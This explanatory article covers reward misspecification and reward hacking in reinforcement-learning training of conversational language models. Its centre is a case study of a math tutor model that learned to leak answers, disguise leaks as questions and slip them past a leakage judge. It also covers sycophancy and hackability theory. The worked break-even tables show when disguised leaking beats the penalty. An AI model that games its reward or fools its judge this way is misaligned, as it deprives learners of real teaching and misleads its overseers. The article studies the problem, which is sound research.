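# Reward misspecification and shortcuts in training language models for conversation

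## What are a conversational training environment and a misspecified reward?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the number an AI system is trained to increase and what its designers want from it. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on whole conversations with students, patients, customers, or people who want help with a letter. What those people need is hard to put into a number, so developers reward something easier to count instead.

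Suppose a developer trains a model to tutor mathematics. The model discusses a problem with a student, the student writes down a final answer, and the model's reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Students of good tutors do tend to get answers right, but the model can get the reward more reliably by stating the solution for the student to copy than by asking questions. The reward doesn't measure whether the student learned, which is what the developer wanted.

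### The parts of the environment

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes a training environment built for this kind of tutor, with parts that are typical of such environments.

The *policy* is the language model under training, seen as a rule that chooses the next reply based on the conversation so far. Their policy was a fairly small tutor model with 7 billion parameters. The user can be a real person, but during training is usually a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the student. The student model stays fixed while the tutor changes. The conversation history is the policy's only input, and it grows with every utterance. The student model picks its words partly at random, so the same hint can produce a good attempt in one conversation and confusion in another.

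The conversation, or episode, ends when the tutor closes it or after 16 turns. The student model then writes several final answers, a program compares each with the known solution, and the share of correct answers becomes the score. (The full reward also includes a penalty for bad teaching. The tutor described above is the case where that penalty is set to zero.) The score is for the whole conversation, not for individual turns. A complete conversation generated and scored in this way is called a *rollout*.

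The *true objective* is what the designers want, and it usually lies outside the environment. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge this in their own work, noting that real learning would show up in a delayed test of whether the student can transfer the method to new problems. A training run that needs thousands of scores cannot easily wait for such a test.

### One training step, with numbers

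Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to use scores to change a model's behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The older standard method trains a second large network to estimate what an attempt is expected to score. GRPO doesn't need that network, because it compares each attempt's score with the average of several attempts at the same problem.

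Take one algebra problem and four rollouts. After each conversation the student model writes four final answers. In the first rollout all four are correct, in the second two are, and in the third and fourth only one is. The scores are 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each score gives its *advantage*:

| Rollout | Score | Advantage | Effect on the tutor's replies in it |
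|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.5 | more likely |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | no push |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | less likely |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | less likely |

The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which here would give roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Some later work, such as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), leaves out this division. The division doesn't change the signs, which determine what the model does more of.

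Suppose the tutor in the first rollout, which scored best, gave the answer away. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the tutor produced in that conversation gets the same +0.5, so the update makes the leak more likely along with the greeting and the decent opening question, even though nobody asked for leaking. If rollouts 3 and 4 contained patient, well-judged hints to a student who had not quite reached the answer, the update makes those hints less likely.

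The advantages depend only on how the rollouts' scores compare with each other. Once all four rollouts leak, they all score 1.0 and every advantage is zero, so the reward stops increasing the leaking but does nothing to reduce it.

GRPO penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. But the penalty depends only on how much the word probabilities have changed, so it doesn't distinguish a leak from a good new hint.

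A behaviour also has to appear before training can reinforce it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this for an idealised version of reward training with such a brake. In that setting, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is associated with high reward among the starting model's replies, with the highest rewards counting disproportionately. The size of the shift is also proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of those replies that show the behaviour, so there is no shift if *p* is zero. This is a problem for tutoring because developers have mostly trained language models to answer questions, so some early rollouts are very likely to contain the answer.

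### Where the number comes from

The tutor's score is a checkable outcome because a program compares the student's answer with a known solution. The score is hard to dispute but very narrow, since it ignores how the student reached the answer. No such check exists for counselling or general advice, so developers use other sources of reward.

A *reward model* is trained on human comparisons of replies to predict which reply people would prefer, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. It combines many different reasons for liking a reply into one score, and surface features such as an authoritative tone can strongly affect that score. A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade a reply or a conversation against written criteria, and its blind spots become part of the reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and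 colleagues (2026) trace these gaps source by source and conclude that the common problem is compression, because each scorer gives very different behaviours the same score. The user's own reaction can also serve as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT's training uses feedback from its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### Ways to get the reward wrong

A reward is *misspecified* if it can rank behaviours differently from the true objective. A *shortcut* is a behaviour that raises the reward without providing the service the reward was meant to measure. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy uses shortcuts during training, so that the reward goes up while the true objective stalls or falls. Misspecification does not always lead to reward hacking, since a reward can be misspecified for years without any policy learning a shortcut.

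In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort misspecified rewards into three types. Suppose a city wants short commutes, and gentle acceleration to cut emissions. If its reward includes both goals but gives acceleration too little weight, that is *misweighting*. If it measures average speed instead of commute time, the misspecification is *ontological*, meaning that the reward measures the right idea poorly. If it monitors only the highways, the misspecification is one of *scope*, and congestion can move to the side streets.

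A missing term doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Pan and colleagues class one such case as an ontological fault, a pandemic policy scored without regard to its political consequences, but the missing term could just as well be described as having a weight of zero. The tutor's reward has more than one fault. It measures learning by correct final answers, which is a poor measurement. It has no term for who did the work. It also scores only today's problem and not next week's, which is a fault of scope.

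To find out how much such faults matter, Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Training on five of them lowered the true reward. These were one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with a scope fault. Nine cases are far too few for a general rule, but they suggest that measuring the wrong thing may be worse than measuring the right things in slightly wrong proportions.

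In the traffic case, the policy controlled a car trying to merge onto a highway, and the reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it also lengthened the average commute because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

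This also happens with rewards that seem reasonable. In most of the simulations, the faulty reward was positively correlated with the true one, and hacking still occurred. These were small control networks, so we can't use the count of five in nine to estimate how often conversational rewards fail. But the point about correlation does carry over. Students of good tutors do get answers right, yet rewarding a tutor for its students' right answers doesn't prevent it from leaking the answers.

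*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments that leave a loophole open even when the reward is fine. In the Zurich setup, the tutor can write private planning notes that the student model never sees. If a bug passed those notes to the student, scores would jump with no change to the reward, and the software would need fixing. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

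### Can a stand-in ever be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Write *J*₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π collects under the stand-in, or *proxy*, and *J*₂(π) for its average under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

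In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces a reversal. An omission can be harmless when what it leaves out is small enough. Wrong weights can be harmless too: a proxy that rewards all rooms equally is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms combined, but the proxy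 scores it lower.

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. Language models choose replies with probabilities, which makes them *stochastic* policies. If the robot is stochastic too, leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is no longer harmless. Suppose robot A cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, while robot B cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Because the proxy omits the kitchen, it scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and so ranks A higher. The owner values both rooms equally, which makes A worth 0.6 and B worth 1.5.

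Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for everything it does, each weighted by how often the policy does it. When probabilities can vary freely, a policy can do slightly more of one thing and slightly less of another in any proportion. Unless the two rewards agree on every such trade-off, some change raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other.

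The theorem covers sets of policies with some "volume", in which every probability can be nudged a little in any direction. It still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, since that set also has volume. It does not extend to a finite list of policies. For any true reward, some non-trivial proxy ranks such a list differently without ever reversing a preference. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed, which rules out a degenerate case but doesn't change the conclusion.) Even though a safe proxy exists, the developer may not have picked it.

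A hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. Under the definition, a reward is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and say their definition is arguably too strict.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider it too strict and propose a more practical test. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some *base policy*, such as the model before reward training. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition excludes mediocre results and training on a reward that was never related to the goal. In all five environments they tried, training on the proxy without regularisation produced less true reward than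 the base policy. One environment used a language model, with a larger reward model serving as the true reward, and the true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

For the tutor, the test is whether students learn less from the trained model than they did from the untrained one. This test is useful but lenient, because it misses cases where months of training steadily raise scores without any extra learning. Most people would say that something had gone wrong in those cases, so the working definition above includes a true objective that merely stalls. In practice, researchers look for the two measures to diverge. Baldo and colleagues take a falling score on an outside benchmark, while the reward-model score keeps rising, as the sign of hacking.

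### Mistakes, inability and flattery

Some of a trained model's bad replies come from mistakes or a lack of ability rather than reward hacking. A tutor that slips and writes 7 × 8 = 54 has made a mistake. If the slip leads the student to a wrong answer, the score drops, and training works against it. A tutor that cannot solve the problem lacks ability, which makes its teaching poor and its reward low. More capability should help with that, but it can make reward hacking worse, as happened with the larger networks on the highway ramp.

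A high reward alone does not show that a policy is hacking its reward, since the policy may simply be good at its task. For tutoring systems, Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, count a policy as hacking only if it scores well and also breaks a constraint on good teaching, such as a minimum of mental effort for the student.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, causes the most confusion. Shapira and colleagues define it as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with fact or sound judgment. They exclude errors the model would make without knowing the user's opinion, so one can test for sycophancy by asking the same question with the opinion removed. If the wrong answer disappears, the model was agreeing with the user; otherwise, it probably doesn't know better. Others use the word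 more broadly, as in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it also covers validating doubts and fuelling anger.

Sycophancy is a kind of reply, and reward hacking is a process that can make it common. This happens when a reward favours agreement, so that training produces more of it at the expense of accuracy. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy as one symptom of reward hacking, alongside padding and invented reasoning. Reward hacking can also occur without sycophancy. A tutor that gives away the answer need not flatter anyone, and because the answer is correct, no reply scores higher under a reward that counts only correct answers.

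## What does a tutoring model learn when it is rewarded for its student's correct answers?

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the same mathematics tutor ten times, changing little except how the reward penalized bad teaching. They presented the results in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give its student the answer. With one, it mostly stopped giving away answers in ways that a judge could detect. It is less clear whether the tutor learned to teach, and a 2026 follow-up by two of the same researchers reports less favorable results than the original paper.

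### The experiment

The tutor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has slightly more parameters but is much weaker at the math problems used. Working alone, the student solved about 25% of them and the tutor about 66%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues took the problems from BigMath, a large public collection, and kept only those with a single numerical answer that the student got right in 1% to 60% of its attempts, so that there was something left to teach. They used 10,000 problems for training and held back 500 for testing.

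In about half of the conversations the student opens with an attempted solution, and in the rest the tutor speaks first. The tutor's instructions are never to reveal the answer. The student's instructions mention a scored test at the end and recommend cooperating with the teacher. GRPO compares eight conversations about each problem, so a batch of 16 problems requires 128 conversations. One training run made about 300 updates, covered roughly a fifth of the training problems and cost around $400, so the tutor learned all the behaviour described below fairly quickly.

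The student model writes eight final answers for each conversation. It has the whole transcript in its context each time, so it can use anything the tutor wrote.

### The reward, term by term

The reward for a conversation is

*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1) · λ.

The first term, *r*_sol, is the share of those eight answers that are correct. The second, *r*_ped, is 1 or 0 and comes from a 14-billion-parameter judge model that reads the conversation under two sets of instructions. One set, on leakage, tells the judge to reject a teacher who gives the full answer at the start or lays out all the key steps in one message. The other is meant to capture helpfulness, but most of its criteria are about style. It tells the judge to reject overlong messages, teachers who do most of the talking, switches of language and messages that break off. The judge gives two verdicts under each set, and *r*_ped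 is 1 only if all four are favourable.

When all four are favourable, *r*_ped − 1 is zero and the reward is not reduced. A single rejection makes that term −1, which subtracts the penalty weight λ from the reward. A conversation after which the student gets six of eight answers right earns 0.75 if the judge accepts it. If the judge rejects it, it earns 0.25 when λ is 0.5 and −0.75 when λ is 1.5. A rejected conversation still gets credit for correct answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a variant they call *hard*, in which every rejected conversation gets −λ regardless of the student's answers.

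The formula has two consequences that the paper doesn't discuss. The penalty is all or nothing, so once a conversation contains one leak that the judge will catch, further leaks add no penalty and may still raise *r*_sol. And because GRPO only compares the eight conversations with each other, when all of them are penalised, training still favours the one that produced the most correct answers, which is probably the one with the fullest leak. In the hard variant, if all eight are rejected, they get equal scores, which don't push the model in any direction.

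(The full reward has some small extra terms for format. One of them adds 0.1 when the tutor ends the conversation before the turn limit. Telling the student the answer is a quick way to finish, so this may have pushed slightly in the wrong direction too.)

### With no penalty

The main measure is the *solve-rate gain*, the student's success rate after the conversation minus its success rate before. To measure leakage, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a judge from a different model family, Gemma3-27B, which was not used in training. The untrained tutor produced a gain of 11.3 points and leaked the solution in 29.3% of conversations. After training with λ = 0, the tutor produced a gain of 36.2 points and leaked the solution in 89.5% of conversations.

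Judged by solve rates alone, the training was a great success. The 7-billion-parameter tutor did better than GPT‑4o (33.1 points) and nearly as well as a Qwen model ten times its size that had not had this training (38.7). One of the printed transcripts shows how. In its opening message, the tutor greets the student, suggests breaking the problem down together, and then works through every case of a difficult equation and states the final sum.

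A tutoring model can earn this reward by putting the answer in the transcript, because the student model can find the number and repeat it without following the argument. Wei, Zhang and colleagues' (2025) main criticism of correctness rewards in *UCO* is that such rewards give the same score to a student who understands and a student who echoes the teacher.

The student's improvement is close to what copying would produce. A student who copied every answer would go from its own 25% success rate to near the tutor's 66%, and the actual student rose 36 points, to about 61%. This comparison is an inference that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't make, and it is rough because the 66% measures the tutor solving problems alone, not tutoring.

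If every conversation with a leak lifted the student from 25% to 66%, a gain of 41 points, and every other conversation achieved nothing, the average gain would be 41 points times the share of conversations with a leak. That comes to 12 points for the untrained tutor, against the 11.3 observed, and 37 for the tutor trained at λ = 0, against 36.2. Both estimates are within a point of the observed gains, though they assume no benefit from teaching. The close match must be partly luck, since students surely copy some answers wrongly and get some help from honest hints. But there is little sign that training at λ = 0 taught the tutor anything except to leak more often.

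Most of the models in the comparison that had not been trained on this reward leaked, even though they were instructed not to. In the Qwen family, the leakage rate rose with size, from 29.3% of conversations at 7 billion parameters to 41.9% at 14 billion and 61.0% at 72 billion. Reward training had an existing tendency to amplify, as the result of Shapira and colleagues would suggest. A high leakage rate therefore doesn't prove that a tutor has hacked a reward.

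### With a penalty

The table gives the results for all the settings. The last column uses the copying calculation to show the gain expected in each run if the leaks the judge detected were the only help the student got.

| Setting | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leakage | Gain expected from copying alone (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | 12 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | 37 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 10 |
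| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 4 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 8 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 2 |
| λ = 1.5, with private planning notes | 17.0 | 7.4% | 3 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 2 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0, with private planning notes | 20.5 | 6.9% | 3 |
| Judges only, no *r*_sol | 7.6 | 3.4% | 1 |

A larger penalty generally means fewer leaks and a smaller gain. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that a developer can control with λ, though not very precisely. Between λ = 0.75 and λ = 1.0, leakage rises from 10.6% to 18.4% with no increase in the student's gain. The run at λ = 1.25 has less leakage and a larger gain than the run at 1.0.

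Chance in the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain this gap of nearly eight points. With 500 conversations, leakage rates of this size have a standard error of less than two points each. Of the four tutors trained with λ from 0.75 to 1.5, the one trained at 1.0 also got the lowest score from a separate model that rates teaching quality, taken from the benchmark MathTutorBench. The tutors seem to differ, probably because training runs differ. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report one run per setting and warn that simulated conversations add variance and can make training unstable. They single out λ = 0.75 as a good balance, but a developer who uses that value may not get the same tutor.

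*Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated the original setup, using the same reward at λ = 0.75 to train an 8-billion-parameter tutor that reasons before it replies. Some runs added a reward term for the quality of that reasoning. The four resulting tutors gained 27.5 to 29.4 points, slightly more than the original, but leaked in 17% to 21% of replies. The study used a different judge and counted replies instead of conversations, so the higher leak rate could just as easily come from the measurement as from the tutors.

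The hard variant cut leakage to 5.3%, about the same as the ordinary reward at λ = 1.5, but the gain was only 12.6 points, compared with 21.2 under the ordinary reward. Giving the tutor private planning notes raised the gain to 20.5 points under the hard reward but lowered it to 17.0 under the ordinary reward at λ = 1.5, so the experiment doesn't settle whether planning helps.

Without *r*_sol, the tutor was trained only to satisfy the judge. It hardly leaked at all, but its student gained 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model. The correct-answers term encourages leaking, but it is also the only term that rewards the tutor when the student succeeds.

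The last column of the table is harder to interpret. Without a penalty, leaks account for the whole gain. When λ is 0.5 or higher, they account for a third of it or less, and something else adds 10 to 23 points in most of the penalised runs. Those points could come from real guidance or from leaks that the judge doesn't recognise. The solve rate can't distinguish the two, because even a well-guided conversation ends with the solution written out in the transcript, where the student can read it.

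### Leaks that pass as questions

Some of it was disguised leaking. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that tutors trained with a low penalty used fragments of the answer, such as "2+3=?". By the time a tutor asks this, it has decided that the problem calls for addition and has picked out the two numbers. The student types 5. Formally the tutor asked a question and the student answered it, and a judge who is looking for stated answers may well let it through. (The paper's own example of good teaching, a problem about a calculator, contains a similar move.)

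Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, found more of these shortcuts while building a successor to the tutor. In one, which they call "answer-echo laundering", the tutor tells the student the answer and then asks the student to repeat it, so that the words come from the student. So their rule against leaking is much stricter than the 2025 rule. A question that contains the key step counts as stating it, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" is a leak if the student hasn't yet thought of factoring. Naming the right method before the student has attempted anything is also a leak.

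Macina and colleagues also retested a trained tutor from the older work, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, which the Zurich group had put online. They used their new environment and a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the untrained model it came from.

These figures are several times higher than the 2025 ones, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because the retest used a different judge and different instructions for the tutor and the student. Within the retest, the trained and untrained tutors faced the same conditions, and training had reduced leakage by only ten points. Much of the large apparent improvement in 2025 seems to depend on what counts as a leak.

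The retest also included a harder exam, in which the student had to solve a new problem of the same kind with all the tutor's words blanked out. Macina and colleagues express the gain as a fraction of the room for improvement, so 1 would mean the student went from its starting level to a perfect score. Students of the trained tutor gained 0.13 and students of the untrained one 0.14, so training gave no advantage on this exam. On the 2025 exam, every penalised run except the one without *r*_sol had beaten the untrained model, half of them by a factor of two or more.

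That looks a lot like reward hacking, but two things weaken the case. The student is still a language model, so the new exam is itself a stand-in for learning. Macina and colleagues also acknowledge that the exam is not very sensitive, so it could have missed a modest improvement in teaching. The competent tutors they tried all scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and much of the gain came from the student's own attempts during the conversation.

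### When does a leak pay?

The formula makes it possible to work out how large λ has to be before leaking stops being worthwhile. Write *s* for the average share of correct final answers under some way of tutoring, and *q* for the chance that the judge rejects the conversation. The average reward is then *s* − λ*q*, and leaking beats guiding when

*s*_leak − *s*_guide > λ · (*q*_leak − *q*_guide).

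Leaking an answer raises the average reward when the extra correct answers exceed λ times the added chance of rejection. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers, showing the average reward for four ways of tutoring at four values of λ.

| Way of tutoring | Correct | Rejected | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides the student | 0.40 | 10% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
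| States the answer | 0.90 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −1.35 |
| Leaks in disguise | 0.85 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Says very little | 0.28 | 2% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Stating the answer brings 0.50 more correct answers than guiding and 0.80 more risk of rejection, so it scores worse than guiding once λ exceeds 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. A disguised leak, such as asking "2+3=?", brings 0.45 more correct answers and only 0.20 more risk, so it scores better than guiding until λ reaches 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25, well above any λ that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried. With these numbers, a developer who raised λ from 0.5 to 1.5 would see the open leaks vanish and might conclude that the tutor had learned to guide, when it had only learned to disguise its leaks.

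Raising λ far enough would deter disguised leaks, but it would also penalize honest teaching more heavily, because the judge sometimes rejects it by mistake, here 10% of the time. A tutor that says almost nothing is rarely rejected, and in the table it overtakes the guiding tutor at λ = 1.5, before disguised leaks are deterred. Guiding does not score highest at any value of λ. Stating the answer scores highest when λ is close to zero, disguised leaking from there to about 2, and near-silence above that.

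Improving the judge does more to favor guiding over leaking than raising the penalty does. If the judge caught 70% of the disguised leaks instead of 30%, their break-even point would drop from 2.25 to 0.75, and guiding would be the best policy for any λ between 0.75 and 1.5. The hard variant also helps, because a rejected conversation loses the credit for its correct answers as well. If rejected and accepted conversations produce correct answers equally often, the original break-even point of 2.25 falls to about 1.2.

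A tutor's habit of leaking solutions does not necessarily disappear when it stops raising the reward, since training does not reduce a habit that does not lower the reward. Macina and colleagues saw this when they trained a small tutor with the tougher exam as its reward. Giving away the solution no longer raised the score, but the tutor still did so in 61% of conversations when there was no penalty for it, compared with 31% when there was one.

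### Can a tutor withhold too much?

Education researchers call the underlying problem the *assistance dilemma*, a term from Koedinger and Aleven (2007). With too little help the student gets stuck, and with too much the tutor does the work and the student learns nothing. The λ = 0 tutor gives too much help. The most likely example of too little is LearnLM 2.0, a version of Google's Gemini specialised for teaching, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran on the same 500 problems. It leaked in only 0.9% of conversations and had the highest teaching-quality score of any model, but its student gained just 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that its training may penalise leaking too heavily, which hurts students who need more direct help. Wei and colleagues also attribute the small gain to strict teaching principles.

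But the 4.3 points come from the open-book exam, and a tutor that leaves nothing in the transcript to copy will do badly on that exam whether or not its students learn. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 11.3 points, but by the copying calculation, leaked answers could account for all of them, and LearnLM leaked almost no answers.

There is better evidence that LearnLM gave too little help, and it comes from tutors that withheld just as strictly and did far better on the same kind of exam. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, GPT‑5.2 had no special training for tutoring, leaked in none of its replies as far as the judge could tell, and raised the student's solve rate by 29 to 34 points depending on the prompt. Claude 4 Opus leaked in about a tenth of its replies and gained 33 to 35. So a low gain is not the inevitable price of keeping the answer back. (One result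 in that comparison is hard to square with the copying story: Gemini 3 Pro leaked in about 40% of its replies, and its student gained only 1 to 8 points.)

The trade-off in the λ sweep may then come as much from using a 7-billion-parameter tutor as from teaching itself. A tutor that solves only two thirds of the problems itself will often have no good hint to give. Changing the reward seems to help a little even at that size. Wei and colleagues trained the same starting model with a reward that scores every turn, and tested it with the same problems, student and judge. It reached a gain of 30.2 points with 12.9% leakage, slightly better on both measures than the λ = 1.25 run.

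Simulated students are also unusually patient. A real student who gets only questions in reply may become frustrated. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 9,490 tutoring chats in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* and found that students on real platforms often bypass the guidance and push for what they want. The simulated student in the Zurich experiment never gives up or opens another chatbot, so the experiment probably understates the harm of withholding too much help.

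### The warning and the precautions

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues end their paper with a short warning about misuse. If somebody redefines the reward or sets an unsuitable penalty, the model may learn to teach badly. If the reward is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something that matters, the model may find shortcuts and hack the reward.

The first problem can arise without malice and with hardly any effort. The code is public, and changing λ from 0.75 to 0 trains a model that gives away answers instead of a tutor, for the same $400. The second problem also applies to the paper's own reward, which still allows the "2+3=?" shortcut.

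As precautions, the researchers used more than one dataset and more than one way of evaluating the tutor, and they published the code, the training settings and the rest of the setup. They recommend caution, additional safeguards and proper user testing for anyone who wants to use such a tutor with real students.

The training problems came from seven sources, but all were mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a tutor can leak whatever the source. Using a second judge for the test set was sensible, because a tutor can learn the quirks of the judge it trains against. However, a second judge offers less protection when both judges check for roughly the same kind of leak, as the later retest suggests.

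Openness has arguably been the most useful precaution so far. It let Lee and colleagues reuse the reward on another model, Wei and colleagues repeat the test with the same student and judge, and Macina and colleagues find that the finished tutor still handed over most solutions under a stricter rule. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues left only one precaution, user testing, to others. Every student and judge in their experiment was a language model, and they acknowledge that they had not validated the tutor with real students.

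## Why does a conversation offer shortcuts that a single answer does not?

A conversation offers more shortcuts than a single answer because each reply changes what happens next, and the value of a reply may not show until several turns later or until the conversation is over. A model that writes only one reply can still give away a solution or flatter a user.

### Answering now or asking first

Suppose a user wants a job application letter but doesn't mention whether the job is at a bank or a nursery. The assistant can guess and write the letter, or it can ask. Either way it will write two replies. A grader who reads each reply on its own gives any well-written letter 0.8 and a question 0.3. The assistant guesses right half the time, and then the final letter is worth 0.9 to the user. After a wrong guess the user corrects it, but parts of the first version survive and the final letter is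 worth only 0.5. A letter written after asking is worth 0.9. (All these numbers are invented.)

| First reply | Score of first reply | Score of second reply | Sum | Worth of the final letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses and writes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Asks which job | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Guessing wins by 0.8 to 0.3 when the reward covers only the next reply. It still wins, by 1.6 to 1.1, when the scores of both replies are added together, and the user still gets the worse letter.

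Asking isn't always right, though. If we subtract 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance in answering the question, asking is worth 0.8. Guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.4*g*, where *g* is the chance of guessing right, so asking is better only when *g* is below 75%.

Even a careful rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user responds and what the model does with the response, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They therefore trained small models on comparisons of entire conversations between a teacher and a simulated student. The resulting teacher won 55% of comparisons against one trained on ratings of single replies at 770 million parameters, and 82% at 3 billion. The judge was Gemini Ultra, which had also supplied the preferences for training, so the experiment shows that training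 on whole conversations satisfies a scorer better, but not whether anyone would learn more.

Rewards for checkable answers also discourage questions. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, trained models on complete mathematics problems, where there is never a reason to ask for anything. When a simulated user then revealed a problem bit by bit, the trained models were more inclined to answer straight away than before. Even so, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model in these conversations rose from 35.4% to 47.2%, probably because it had become better at mathematics. It reached 55.4% when the researchers removed a condition or two from some training problems and rewarded the model for not attempting an answer. So the ordinary reward limited the improvement but did not make the model worse. (The new reward has a gap of its own, since a flat refusal earns as much as a useful question.)

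### Rewarding a reply for what it leads to

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by the conversation that follows it. For each candidate reply, GPT‑4o-mini simulates the user for a few more turns, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each conversation's score is its success at the task plus a judge's rating of qualities such as interactivity, minus a penalty for length.

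In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code that also put everything in lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. A judge of helpfulness preferred this reply to one that asked about the user's requirements. A reward for task success alone gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Once the reward included two or three simulated future turns, the question scored much higher.

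The paper reports an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the same 8-billion-parameter model prompted to ask questions, but the absolute gains are modest. The best version for mathematics raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. Rated interactivity rose more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document editing, but interactivity was also part of the reward. A more informative comparison is with a reward that had the same components but was calculated without simulating later turns. It did worse on document editing, which suggests that the extra turns themselves made a difference.

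Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Workers were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the untrained one, and they spent 10.4% less time on the task. Ratings of the untrained model fell between turns six and nine, while those of the trained model rose. This is fairly good evidence that training with a longer horizon can improve the help users receive as well as the model's reward score.

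The trained model also asked too many questions. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. In the letter example, such an assistant would keep asking questions after *g* had passed 75%.

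For a tutor, the reply that looks best on its own may be one that gives the student the answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, addresses this by having the tutor plan a sequence of teaching moves. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a language model reduces the conversation to 25 numbers about the student, such as whether the student is asking a question or sounds positive. The policy uses these numbers to choose among instructing, encouraging, asking a question and bringing the student back to the task, and a language model then writes the reply. The reward is +1 if the student solves the problem within 20 turns and −1 otherwise.

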